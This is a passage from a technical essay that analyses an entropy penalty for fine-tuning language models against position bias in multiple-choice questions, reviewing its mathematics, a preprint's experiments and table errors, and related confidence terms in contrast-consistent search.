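| Dhanakshirur and colleagues | added, for every token | raises it | keep probability off wrong solutions |
| Pereyra and colleagues | subtracted | lowers it | prevent overfitting |
| Fioresi and colleagues | subtracted, for motionless clips | lowers it | stop reliance on scenery |

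### What the gradient does to each option

The penalty acts on the model through the logits. Raising $z_k$ slightly increases option $k$'s own probability at the rate $p_k(1-p_k)$ and lowers that of each other option $j$ at the rate $p_k p_j$. These changes cancel in total, so the entropy changes only through the logarithms that weight them:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k}=-p_k\log p_k+p_k\sum_j p_j\log p_j=-p_k(\log p_k+H).$$

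Gradient descent changes each logit in proportion to $p_k(\log p_k+H)$. These changes sum to zero, so some logits rise and others fall. A logit rises if its option's probability is above $e^{-H}$.

The quantity $e^{H}$ acts as an effective number of options. It is 4 for a uniform distribution over four options and 1 when the answer is certain. Dhanakshirur and colleagues use it as a smooth substitute for counting the answers with nonzero probability. The threshold is one divided by this effective number, and an option gains if its probability is above that.

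In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08, the effective number of options is 2.85 and the threshold is 0.35. Only the leader's probability is above it. The leader's logit changes by +0.34 (times the step size), the runner-up's by −0.10 and the other two by −0.12 each. With probabilities of 0.50, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05, the threshold is 0.36, so the runner-up's logit rises too. The gap between the top two still widens because the leader's logit rises by 0.16 and the runner-up's by only 0.04.

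Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, prove that the leading option always gets a strictly larger increase than any less probable option. Entropy is the average of $-\log p$, so it can't be smaller than the leader's own $-\log p$. The leader's factor $\log p+H$ is therefore never negative. Any other option that rises has both a smaller $p$ and a smaller factor, so their product is smaller too. An option that doesn't rise also gains less than the leader. If there is a single leader, a small step down the entropy gradient strengthens it and can't replace it.

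This applies only to steps taken directly on the logits of one ordering. Real training changes weights shared by all orderings and questions, so making the model more confident in one answer can change which option it ranks highest for another ordering or question.

Even on the logits, keeping the leading answer ahead can reinforce the bias, because a biased model may favor that answer for its position. In the example with gaps of 1 and 2, lowering the entropy of each ordering strengthens X in one and Y in the other. The slope of mean entropy is −0.166 with respect to the position gap and +0.031 with respect to the content gap, so the entropy penalty alone would widen the position gap and slightly narrow the content gap.

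Kang and Guo show that if a model ranks the same class first for every image in a batch, that class's average probability is at least $e^{-\bar H}$, where $\bar H$ is the mean entropy. The same bound holds for answer slots. If the model ranks slot A first in every ordering and the mean entropy falls to 0.1, A's average probability is at least 0.905. Minimizing entropy without a bias term would turn a mild preference for A into near certainty.

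### Why the penalty prevents collapse better than it reverses it

At the uniform distribution, every $\log p_k$ equals $-\log n$ and $H$ equals $\log n$. So $\log p_k + H$ is zero for every option, and the gradient is zero where the penalty is highest.

With two options, the strength of the gradient is easy to follow. If $g$ is the leader's logit advantage and $p$ its probability, then

$$\frac{dH}{dg}=-g\,p\,(1-p).$$

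The pull towards confidence is strongest, at 0.224, when the leading answer has a probability of about 0.82. When that probability has fallen to 0.525, the pull is 0.025, about a ninth of its peak. The pull is also weak, at 0.033, when the probability is 0.993, because there is little entropy left to remove.

The penalty therefore steadily counteracts flattening in a model that starts out fairly decided, but has only a weak effect on one that has already flattened. Weak gradients need not stall training, since optimizers such as AdamW, which Guda and colleagues used, rescale them. The gradient's direction is a harder problem because, close to uniform, tiny differences between the options determine which one the penalty strengthens, and those differences may come from position or batch noise as easily as from content. So it makes sense to include the penalty in the loss from the first step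 instead of adding it once collapse has appeared.

### How large the weight can be

The balance near the uniform distribution depends on two variances. Let $w$ be the variance of the content scores over a question's contents, and let $v$ be the variance of the position offsets over the positions, as before. Suppose both are small.

The entropy of one ordering is then about $\log n$ minus half the variance of its logits. Over all orderings, every content meets every position equally often, so scores and offsets are uncorrelated and the variance of the logits averages $w+v$. Mean entropy is therefore

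$$\bar H\approx\log n-\frac{w+v}{2}.$$

Raw PBM is about $v/n^2$, because near uniform a small change in a logit changes its probability by $1/n$ as much. Together they give

$$\text{PBM}+\lambda \bar H\;\approx\;\lambda\log n-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,w+\left(\frac{1}{n^2}-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)v .$$

For any positive $\lambda$, the coefficient of $w$ is negative, so the loss falls as differences between contents grow. The uniform distribution is therefore no longer a minimum, and training can move the model away from it, as Guda and colleagues intended.

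The coefficient of $v$ has to stay positive, or the loss would also fall as position offsets grow. This requires $\lambda<2/n^2$, which is a strict limit for questions with many options. A second limit comes from comparing a uniform model with one far from uniform that always answers A with certainty. The model that always answers A has the maximum PBM, $(n-1)/n^2$, and no entropy, while the uniform model has no PBM and an entropy of $\log n$. Always answering A therefore has the lower loss if $\lambda>(n-1)/(n^2\log n)$.

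| Options | $\lambda$ above which growing offsets lower the loss near uniform | $\lambda$ above which always answering A beats uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.361 |
| 3 | 0.222 | 0.202 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.135 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.099 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.053 |

With raw PBM, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 would be safe for up to four options but too large for five. On eight-option questions, a model that always answers A would have a loss of 0.109, about half the 0.208 of a uniform model. Using one fixed weight for datasets with different numbers of options would therefore be a bad idea.

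The logarithmic form removes most of this danger. Near the uniform distribution, it is about $v$ instead of $v/n^2$, so the coefficient of $v$ becomes $1-\lambda/2$ and the limit on $\lambda$ rises to 2 for any number of options (or to $2n$ if the formula sums over contents). Guda and colleagues use $\lambda = 0.1$, a twentieth of the limit of 2. The model also can't lower its loss by becoming certain about a letter, because that would push some probabilities to zero and their logarithms to minus infinity.

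But the logarithmic form also weakens the penalty. As shown earlier, it grows with confidence even if the offsets stay the same. Near uniform it is more exactly $v\left(1+\frac{w}{n-1}\right)$, so the loss becomes

$$B_{\log}+\lambda \bar H\;\approx\;\lambda\log n+\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)v+\left(\frac{v}{n-1}-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)w .$$

Differences between content scores now lower the loss only if $v<\lambda(n-1)/2$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the variance must be below 0.15 for four options, a standard deviation of about 0.39 logits. For two options it must be below 0.05, a position gap of about 0.45. If the offsets are larger than that, the bias term pushes the model towards indecision more strongly than the entropy penalty pushes it away, and training reduces the content scores along with the offsets. The entropy penalty becomes the stronger of the two only after most of the position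 bias has gone.

### Why leaving the uniform distribution can still fail

The uniform distribution is now unstable only in the sense that it is a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. To lower the loss, the network must increase the differences between contents without increasing the position offsets equally. A network that can only scale all its logits together may not find a way to lower the loss.

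Scaling up from uniform multiplies $w$ and $v$ by the same factor. For raw PBM, the loss then falls only if

$$\frac{w}{v}>\frac{2}{\lambda n^2}-1 .$$

With two options and $\lambda=0.1$, the right-hand side is 4, so the content gap must be more than twice the position gap. For the logarithmic form, the condition is $w/v>2/\lambda-1=19$, so the standard deviation of the content scores must be more than about 4.4 times that of the offsets. Questions that a model answers by position fall far short of these thresholds, so for them the uniform distribution is still the lowest point on the path, with or without the penalty.

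The penalty therefore makes a confident, consistent answer the best available outcome, but whether training reaches it depends on the weights. How separately a network can adjust content and position remains uncertain. A larger $\lambda$ relaxes the condition, but if scaling is the only change the network can make, the position bias grows as the model becomes more confident.

### The two-option example completed

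The table gives the losses for the contents X and Y with $\lambda=0.1$. The biased model has a content gap of 1 and a position gap of 2. In the flattened model, both gaps are a tenth as large. The repaired model has a content gap of 1 and no position gap.

| Model | PBM | Mean entropy | Loss with raw PBM | Loss with logarithmic form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 0.117 | 0.387 | 0.155 | 1.46 |
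| Flattened | 0.0025 | 0.687 | 0.071 | 0.079 |
| Uniform | 0 | 0.693 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Repaired | 0 | 0.582 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| 99% on the same content | 0 | 0.056 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 99% on whichever content comes first | 0.240 | 0.056 | 0.246 | 7.89 |

The uniform and repaired models both score zero on PBM, but the entropy penalty favors the repaired model by 0.011.

That margin is small compared with what the biased model gains by flattening its predictions. Dividing its logits by ten cuts the raw loss from 0.155 to 0.071, and making the predictions uniform cuts it slightly further. Flattening therefore still reduces this loss a lot, though another change now reduces it more.

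If training can move the two gaps independently, raw PBM with the penalty moves both in the right direction from the start. Its slope at the biased model is −0.049 for the content gap and +0.066 for the position gap, so gradient descent widens the first and narrows the second. The entropy penalty slightly weakens both effects, since the slopes without it would be −0.052 and +0.083. At a $\lambda$ of about 0.5, the slope for the position gap would reach zero and the bias would stop shrinking.

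With the logarithmic form, the slope is +0.44 for the content gap and +1.50 for the position gap, so descent narrows both, the position gap over three times as fast. If we follow the slopes in small steps, the content gap falls from 1 to roughly 0.75 by the time the position gap reaches 0.45. From there, the entropy penalty outweighs the bias term's effect on content, and the content gap starts to grow again. X still leads, so the penalty strengthens the model's preference for X, which ends up larger than it was at the start.

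Guda and colleagues describe the penalty as helping the model to maintain its confidence, but once the position gap is gone, the loss keeps falling as confidence rises, and no term limits the increase. A model that gives X a probability of 0.731 in both orderings has a loss of 0.058. Raising that probability to 0.99 cuts the loss by nine tenths, although the model has learned nothing new about the question. Giving Y a probability of 0.99 instead results in the same loss, whichever answer is correct.

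Pereyra and colleagues tried a threshold that could limit this kind of excess. Their confidence penalty applied only when entropy fell below a threshold $\Gamma$, which sped up training but added one more number to tune. For debiasing, the reverse would be $\lambda\max(0,H-\Gamma)$, which penalizes entropy only above the threshold. With $\Gamma=0.6$, the penalty would be zero for the repaired model's entropy of 0.582 but still positive for the uniform model's 0.693. Choosing $\Gamma$ is difficult because the right amount of doubt differs between questions.

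### Entropy of each ordering and entropy of the average

Averaging the answer distributions over orderings before taking the entropy also rules out the uniform shortcut. Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021) did this for image classifiers in *MEMO*, averaging over altered copies of one picture. They point out that when a model's predictions are confident but conflicting, the mean of their separate entropies is low, but the entropy of their average is high.

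The two quantities differ by a measure of disagreement. With $\bar P$ as the averaged distribution,

$$H(\bar P)=\underbrace{\frac{1}{n!}\sum_\pi H(P_\pi)}_{\text{indecision}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{n!}\sum_\pi \mathrm{KL}(P_\pi\,\|\,\bar P)}_{\text{inconsistency}} .$$

This follows from writing each KL divergence as $\sum_i P_\pi(o_i)\log P_\pi(o_i)-\sum_i P_\pi(o_i)\log\bar P(o_i)$ and averaging over the orderings. The first part gives minus the mean entropy and the second gives $H(\bar P)$. This average is called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero only if all orderings give the same distribution, which is also when PBM is zero.

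Minimizing $H(\bar P)$ therefore penalizes both indecision and inconsistency, without a separate bias term. The parts of $H(\bar P)$ for the models in the example are as follows.

| Model | Mean entropy | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 0.387 | 0.282 | 0.668 |
| Flattened | 0.687 | 0.005 | 0.692 |
| Uniform | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Repaired | 0.582 | 0 | 0.582 |
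| 99% on the same content | 0.056 | 0 | 0.056 |
| 99% on whichever content comes first | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0.693 |

Flattening the biased model now raises the loss from 0.668 to 0.692, whereas it more than halved the kind of loss Guda and colleagues use. The slopes at the biased model also have the right signs, since the loss falls as the content gap grows (−0.054) and rises as the position gap grows (+0.034).

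The last row shows the weakness. A model with no preference between contents has a uniform average however strongly it favors a position, so its loss is 0.693 whether it puts all its probability on the first slot or splits it evenly between the two. Minimizing $H(\bar P)$ therefore creates no pressure to remove the position bias.

Other methods combine the same parts differently. *PACT* (2026), a method for tuning models that answer with a single token, includes a term for the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two orderings. This term penalizes inconsistency but not indecision, so by itself it would allow the uniform shortcut. It is bounded, at $\log 2$ for two orderings, so one confidently wrong ordering can't dominate the loss as it can with squared logarithms. Kang and Guo average over different images instead of orderings of one question, and they reward the divergence. Different images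 should usually get different labels, so agreement across the batch is a sign of collapse.

Writing these losses as mean entropy plus $\mu$ times the Jensen–Shannon divergence puts them on one scale. Near the uniform distribution, that divergence is about $v/2$. The entropy of the average has $\mu=1$. Raw PBM with an entropy penalty has $\mu=2/(\lambda n^2)$, so the limit $\lambda<2/n^2$ is equivalent to $\mu>1$. Guda and colleagues' logarithmic loss has $\mu=2/\lambda$, which is 20 with their weight.

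A model that can only scale its logits moves away from uniform if $w/v$ is greater than $\mu-1$. At $\mu=1$, any difference between the contents is enough, but near uniform the loss doesn't push against position offsets. At $\mu=20$ the loss pushes strongly against the offsets, but the variance of the content scores must be more than 19 times that of the offsets before scaling up lowers the loss. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore balances the risk of leaving the position offsets in place against the risk of the model staying at uniform. The best value depends on how much of a model's preference on its training questions comes from position.

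## What the fine-tuning experiments found

Guda and colleagues used four sets of questions to test the penalized loss on three language models with roughly 3 billion parameters each. The models were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from Alibaba, Phi-2 from Microsoft and Llama-3.2-3B from Meta.

| Dataset | Subject | Options | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | grade-school science | 4 | 1,119 | 1,172 |
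| TeleQnA | telecommunications | 2 to 5 | 1,461 | 366 |
| MedMCQA | medical exams | 4 | 5,000 | 4,183 |
| QASC | grade-school science | 8 | 8,134 | 926 |

The prompts number the options from 1 instead of lettering them. The correct answers served only for testing.

The experiments used LoRA, which keeps a model's original weights fixed and adds a trained matrix to some of them. Each added matrix had rank 1, the lowest possible, meaning it is the product of a single column and a single row of numbers. A 2,000 by 2,000 weight matrix has 4 million entries, but its rank-1 update requires training only 4,000 numbers. The updates were applied to the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. Each epoch, or round of training, used 64 randomly drawn questions with at most 24 orderings each, and the entropy weight $\lambda$ was 0.1. Training on ARC took five epochs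 and 143 seconds, so the run used at most 320 questions. Flattening seemed most plausible in small, brief runs like this one.

They compared fine-tuning with three methods that don't use gradient training:

- PriDe, by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, divides out the model's prior over option IDs, estimated here on a tenth of the data.
- Bias node pruning, by Choi and colleagues, removes weights in the model's last layer that contribute to the bias.
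- Grey-box weighting, by Wei and colleagues, combines the model's predictions for an ordering and its reverse.

They also averaged the untuned models' answers over the orderings, a method they call majority voting. Averaging brings PBM to zero by construction but requires running the model on up to 24 orderings of the options for every question.

### The averages and what drives them

The table gives the mean relative change from the untuned model, over all models and datasets. The spread of accuracy is its standard deviation across answer orderings.

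| Method | PBM | Spread of accuracy | Accuracy | RStd | CKLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with the penalty | −58.6% | −27.6% | +20.0% | −7.6% | +92.8% |
| Grey-box weighting | −36.4% | +94.0% | +7.7% | −4.5% | +67.7% |
| Bias node pruning | −11.9% | −13.1% | +6.4% | 0.0% | +65.3% |
| PriDe | +188.0% | −4.0% | +41.9% | −24.0% | +43.2% |

Fine-tuning reduced PBM and the spread of accuracy the most. These results are averages of ratios, so a model that starts with a low score can dominate them. Llama's accuracy on QASC rose from 0.489 to 0.951, a relative gain of 94%, but the median gain across the twelve model-dataset pairs was only about 4%, and accuracy fell in four of them.

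The rise in CKLD is even less representative. It comes almost entirely from Qwen on MedMCQA, where CKLD rose nearly fourteenfold but stayed tiny, going from 0.0006 to 0.0082. Without that result, CKLD would have fallen by about 13% on average.

Fine-tuning's lead over grey-box weighting also depends heavily on the model. For Qwen, grey-box weighting had a lower PBM and higher accuracy than fine-tuning on ARC, TeleQnA and MedMCQA. Much of fine-tuning's advantage in PBM comes from Llama, the model whose accuracy it hurt most. For Llama, fine-tuning had the lower PBM on all four datasets but the lower accuracy on all except QASC. Fine-tuning may still be preferable where speed matters, because grey-box weighting has to run the model on two orderings of every question.

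### Where accuracy rose and where it fell

Averaging an untuned model's answer distribution over different answer orderings shows roughly how the model would answer without position bias. A method that removes only that bias should therefore bring accuracy on a single ordering close to the accuracy of the averaged distribution.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy of the average before | Accuracy after | PBM before | PBM after |
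|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ARC | 0.804 | 0.839 | 0.808 | 0.0268 | 0.0151 |
| Qwen, TeleQnA | 0.546 | 0.571 | 0.544 | 0.0214 | 0.0182 |
| Qwen, MedMCQA | 0.481 | 0.487 | 0.480 | 0.0577 | 0.0363 |
| Qwen, QASC | 0.895 | 0.947 | 0.970 | 0.0110 | 0.0031 |
| Llama, ARC | 0.518 | 0.537 | 0.534 | 0.0091 | 0.0034 |
| Llama, TeleQnA | 0.454 | 0.516 | 0.383 | 0.0053 | 0.0002 |
| Llama, MedMCQA | 0.370 | 0.384 | 0.321 | 0.0167 | 0.0000 |
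| Llama, QASC | 0.489 | 0.837 | 0.951 | 0.0046 | 0.0026 |

Training was most successful on QASC, where both models ended up more accurate than their own averages had been, although they were never shown a correct answer. Part of the reason may be that 24 random orderings out of 40,320 don't completely cancel the effect of position. A given answer appears under a given number three times on average, but often only once or five times. Training may also have strengthened preferences for content, which helps when most of those preferences are right, as Llama's were on QASC.

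By contrast, Llama's accuracy on MedMCQA fell from 0.370 to 0.321, which is about 200 fewer right answers on the 4,183 test questions. Chance is 0.25, so the model lost around 40% of its margin over guessing. Before training it strongly favored one option number, with an RStd of 0.318 out of a possible 0.433. Afterwards its RStd was 0.005 and its PBM rounded to zero, so by both metrics the bias had practically disappeared. Removing the bias alone should have raised accuracy slightly, towards 0.384. The drop on TeleQnA was larger in percentage points, but it amounts to only 26 answers because there are 366 test questions.

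The threshold derived earlier for the logarithmic loss, $v=\lambda(n-1)/2$, offers a partial explanation. For untuned Llama on MedMCQA, PBM implies an offset variance $v$ of about 0.27, above the threshold of 0.15, so content preferences should shrink at first. On QASC, $v$ is 0.29, below the threshold of 0.35, so they should grow. On ARC, $v$ is just below the threshold. TeleQnA doesn't fit, because accuracy fell even though $v$ is also below the threshold. The approximations are rough and there are only four datasets, so the match could be luck.

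### A collapse that PBM records as an improvement

The strongest evidence of collapse comes from the transfer tests, in which Guda and colleagues trained a model on one dataset and tested it on the others. These are Llama's results on QASC before training and after training on TeleQnA:

| Llama on QASC | PBM | Accuracy | Fluctuation rate | RStd | CKLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0046 | 0.489 | 0.654 | 0.202 | 0.48 |
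| After training on TeleQnA | 0.0012 | 0.137 | 0.995 | 0.329 | 3.57 |

PBM fell by 74%. Yet accuracy fell almost to the chance level of 0.125, and reversing the options changed nearly every answer.

The last two columns show how the model was answering. A model that always gives the same option number has a recall of 1 for that number and 0 for the other seven, so its RStd is $\sqrt7/8\approx0.331$. The trained model's RStd is almost exactly this value. Its CKLD is also consistent with a model that gives one number about 99% of the time and spreads the rest of its answers evenly. So the model almost always chose the same number, even though its PBM was about 1% of the ceiling for eight options.

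These two facts are compatible only if the preference was very slight. Suppose the model gives its favorite number a probability of $1/8+e$ in every ordering and divides the rest evenly, so that each other number gets $1/8-e/7$. A given content sits at the favorite number in one eighth of the orderings. The variance of its probability, and hence PBM, is

$$\frac18\,e^2+\frac78\left(\frac e7\right)^2=\frac{e^2}{7}.$$

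A PBM of 0.0012 gives $e\approx0.092$. The favorite number therefore has a probability of only about 0.22, and each of the others about 0.11. The entropy of that distribution is 2.05, compared with a maximum of 2.08 for eight options.

The estimate doesn't depend much on the even split. The variance from the gap between the favorite number and the others is $e^2/7$, and any other unevenness can only add to it. The favorite number's average share is therefore at most 0.22, and since that number is nearly always the top answer, no other option has more. This puts the effective number of options at no less than about 4.6, compared with 7.7 under the even split.

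All this is inferred from the other metrics, because Guda and colleagues report no entropies. PBM on QASC is also an estimate from at most 24 orderings. But it's hard to see what else could produce both a PBM this low and the same answer nearly every time.

Llama's other twelve transfer results support the same conclusion. PBM and accuracy fell in all twelve, and the fluctuation rate rose in nine. Shrinking all the logits equally wouldn't have changed any answers, so Llama's content preferences must have shrunk proportionally more than its position offsets. One explanation is that training weakened content preferences in general but removed only the offsets that the training questions had in common.

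Qwen also failed on QASC after training on ARC, but it became more biased by every metric. Accuracy fell from 0.895 to 0.301, PBM rose from 0.0110 to 0.0214, and RStd rose to 0.295. By the same formula, a favored number could have an average probability of up to 0.51. This looks more like growing confidence in a position. The bias term should prevent that, but it was applied to four-option questions, and its effect apparently didn't carry over to questions with eight.

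It is less certain whether Llama also collapsed on the datasets it trained on. After training on TeleQnA, its PBM on that dataset was 0.0002, yet reversing the options changed 33% of its answers. The leading options on those questions must have been nearly tied, as with the flips on MedMCQA, because the probability of a given option's content typically moved by at most 2.5 percentage points. On the other questions, the model could have been confident or undecided, since PBM would be low either way.

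### Errors in the tables

Some of the preprint's figures contradict each other, so the averages above may be unreliable. The largest conflict is in the results for Phi-2, where the appendix comparing the methods and the appendix on transfer give different numbers for the same fine-tuning on the same dataset.

| Phi-2 | Before: PBM, accuracy | After, in the method comparison | After, in the transfer results |
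|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.0269, 0.552 | 0.0214, 0.559 | 0.0148, 0.755 |
| TeleQnA | 0.0303, 0.257 | 0.0255, 0.264 | 0.0260, 0.353 |
| MedMCQA | 0.0512, 0.341 | 0.0418, 0.347 | 0.0013, 0.357 |
| QASC | 0.0314, 0.158 | 0.0249, 0.164 | 0.0002, 0.300 |

The headline averages match only the figures from the transfer results, which give mean changes of −60% for PBM, +21% for accuracy and −28% for the spread of accuracy. The figures from the method comparison give −45%, +7% and −21%. With these, the method still reduces bias on average, but the gain in accuracy is two thirds smaller.

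Even the accuracies before fine-tuning are uncertain. On QASC, untuned Phi-2 scores 0.630 in the main results but 0.158 in both appendices, and untuned Qwen scores 0.737 in the main results but 0.895 in the appendices. Qwen's rise to 0.970, which counts as a success, could therefore be a gain of 23 points or of 7.

The summary of the transfer tests averages the wrong results. It reports that Llama's accuracy on the other datasets rose 28% after training on TeleQnA, but the full results show that it fell 16% on ARC, 9% on MedMCQA and 72% on QASC, an average loss of 32%. The 28% is the average gain of the Llama models trained directly on each of those three datasets. All eight rows of the summary contain the same error, so none of them measures transfer. In the actual transfer results, Llama's accuracy fell by 20% on average, and Qwen's PBM rose in five of twelve tests, although Guda and colleagues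 write that transfer consistently lowers it. Phi-2 did benefit in several cases. Its accuracy on QASC reached 0.927 after training on MedMCQA, oddly about three times what it reached after training on QASC itself.

In the summary, CKLD rises more than two-hundredfold for Qwen trained on MedMCQA, but a misplaced number accounts for virtually the whole increase. In one row of the transfer results, the entries have slipped a column to the left, so a fluctuation rate of 0.1869 appears where a CKLD of 0.0004 belongs. The researchers tried to explain the increase by suggesting that greater consistency may have moved the model away from the frequencies in the answer key.

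The Llama model trained on ARC and the one trained on QASC have the same PBM, RStd, fluctuation rate and accuracy to four decimal places on TeleQnA, and again on MedMCQA. Two separately trained models are unlikely to match that closely, so one set of results is probably a copy of the other. Llama may therefore have only ten distinct transfer results, rather than twelve.

PriDe's PBM values can't all be right either. Phi-2's value on QASC is 0.1273, above the ceiling of $7/64\approx0.109$. That ceiling applies to any set of orderings, including a sample of 24. On ARC, Qwen with PriDe has a PBM of 0.163, or 87% of the four-option ceiling, and an accuracy of 0.80. A model that close to the ceiling would choose each option's content about equally often, so it couldn't be right 80% of the time. Perhaps the adjusted probabilities no longer summed to 1 when PBM was computed. The reported 188% increase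 in bias therefore doesn't justify ranking PriDe below fine-tuning. PriDe's reported 42% gain in accuracy is also doubtful, since the individual results in the method comparison average to a gain of 4%.

Fluctuation rates are hard to compare across datasets, and sometimes within one. After fine-tuning on QASC, Qwen was right on 97.0% of questions, with a spread of 0.4 points across orderings. An answer that is right in both orders hasn't changed, so reversing the options could change at most about 6% of answers, but the reported rate is 11.9%. On MedMCQA, untuned Qwen and Qwen with pruned nodes have almost the same PBM and accuracy, but their fluctuation rates are 0.896 and 0.242. Some runs may have compared option numbers instead of contents. When the order of four options is reversed, a model that keeps choosing the same content must pick a different number, so that mistake would make a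 consistent model appear inconsistent. The evidence for Llama's collapse on QASC doesn't depend on fluctuation rates, since RStd and CKLD support the same conclusion.

### The missing comparison

None of these results isolates the effect of the entropy penalty. Guda and colleagues report seeing models lower the bias by making the options equally probable, but they give no results from fine-tuning without the penalty. The gains on QASC might have come from the bias term alone, and Llama's losses might have been the same or worse without the penalty.

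They also report no results for other values of $\lambda$ and no measure of calibration, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. They don't report repeated runs with different random seeds either, so it's unclear how much the outcome depends on which few hundred questions a model was trained on.

Nobody seems to have filled these gaps since, or published a replication. In *TINY*, Guda (2025) had presented the metric and the faster majority voting at a workshop, apparently before the fine-tuning existed. The full paper by Guda and colleagues appeared in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in December 2025, and the preprint had not been revised by January 2026. He, Zheng and Han (2026) cite 144 works in *A Survey on Selection Bias in Large Language Models*, but not Guda and colleagues' paper. They note that most debiasing studies use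 models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, which are larger than the ones Guda and colleagues used, and that it is still unclear whether the findings hold for much larger models.

Two training runs would isolate the penalty's effect if they shared starting weights, questions, sampled orderings and random seed, and differed only in using $\lambda=0$ or $\lambda=0.1$. Llama on MedMCQA would be the natural first case, with QASC for contrast. Both runs should be repeated with raw PBM, because the logarithm itself pushes the model towards indecision and the penalty might only be repairing that damage.

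Each run should record entropy as a share of its maximum, separately for questions on which the untuned model's averaged distribution had a clear favorite. It should also record accuracy and whether the most common choice across 24 orderings is right, which Zheng, Yuan and colleagues record for their own training method. If entropy climbs towards its maximum on the clear-favorite questions when $\lambda=0$ but not when $\lambda=0.1$, the penalty prevents collapse. If it climbs in neither run, training this short doesn't cause collapse and the penalty is unnecessary there. If it climbs in both, the weight is too small, and a sweep from perhaps 0.01 to 1 would help find a better one.

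Higher confidence alone wouldn't show that the penalty preserved what the model knows, because multiplying a flattened model's logits by a constant greater than one also raises its confidence without changing any of its answers. A fair comparison would therefore rescale the logits of the model trained without the penalty until both models have the same mean entropy. If the model trained with the penalty is still more accurate and changes its answers less often when the options are reordered, the penalty has protected preferences about content that rescaling can't restore.

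Such a study would be cheap. The reported training times range from 91 to 143 seconds, so six values of $\lambda$ with five seeds each, for all twelve pairs of a model and a dataset, would take around 12 hours of training. (Guda and colleagues also put the cost of a run at $6 to $9, at $3.06 an hour. That would be two to three hours, so the times in seconds probably leave out evaluation.)

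## Confidence terms in other training objectives

Guda and colleagues never trained without their penalty, but researchers have tested three earlier methods with and without their confidence terms. In each, part of the system could have met its training goal by spreading its probability evenly. That part is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal states as input in contrast-consistent search, an image classifier in MEMO, and a deliberately biased helper model in Learned-Mixin +H.

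### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out which statements a language model internally represents as true, without using its answers or any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The model reads both, and the researchers record its hidden state for each, which is the list of numbers it has computed by the last token. They then subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and do the same for "No", because otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the word itself. (PriDe does something similar for option letters when it divides out a preference that is the same for every question.)

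A probe, meaning a small classifier that takes hidden states as input, gives the two texts probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true. Training changes only the probe, so the language model stays as it was. Since a statement and its negation can't both be true, the probabilities should sum to 1. For each question the loss is

$$L=\underbrace{(p^++p^--1)^2}_{\text{consistency}}+\underbrace{\min(p^+,p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}} .$$

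The consistency term is zero if the probe outputs 0.5 for every input, much as PBM is zero for a uniform answer distribution. The confidence term penalizes the probe for outputting 0.5.

| $p^+$, $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4, 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The confidence term also has a shortcut: a probe that calls every text false brings it to zero. Each term therefore blocks the other's shortcut. Together they still don't determine whether a high output means true or false, because (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) have the same loss. Burns and colleagues scored every probe under both readings and kept the higher accuracy.

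Over ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot answers, which are the model's own answers after shifting the decision threshold until half of them fall on each side. The average leaves out a sixth model because it had already trained on most of the datasets. Accuracy rose from 58.8% to 71.5% for T5 but fell from 64.3% to 62.1% for RoBERTa. A probe trained with labels on the same hidden states reached 83.7%, so CCS missed a good deal of the information in them.

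CCS also depended less on prompt wording. The standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts was 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the calibrated answers. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the prompt, the calibrated accuracy of the UnifiedQA model fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

The last two rows of the table reveal an asymmetry. Calling both texts true costs twice as much as calling both false, because the confidence term looks only for probabilities near 0. If a probe has to give the same probability $k$ to every text, its loss is $(2k-1)^2+k^2$, which is lowest at $k=0.4$. There is no reason to want that lean towards "false". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, replaced the term with

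$$\min(p^+,\;p^-,\;1-p^+,\;1-p^-)^2 .$$

With the correction, (0, 0) and (1, 1) both have a loss of 1, and the best constant outputs are 0.4 and 0.6. The correction doesn't affect pairs that sum to 1, because then $1-p^+$ equals $p^-$. It matters for pairs whose two members the probe can't distinguish.

### What the confidence term in CCS turned out to do

In CCS, the confidence term did far more than rule out the even split. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on hidden states of Llama-2-7B with each term left out in turn, using 30 random starting points per dataset. They also tried to prevent the even split without the confidence term. A linear probe can produce an even split by shrinking its weights to zero or by pointing in a direction along which the training data don't vary. Such a direction often exists because a hidden state has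 more dimensions than there are examples. The last column gives the accuracy of probes trained with only the consistency term after both of these solutions were blocked.

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only | Consistency only, routes closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% | 59% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% | 74% |
| Cities | 99% | 98% | 70% | 67% |
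| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% | 64% |
| IMDB film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% | 58% |

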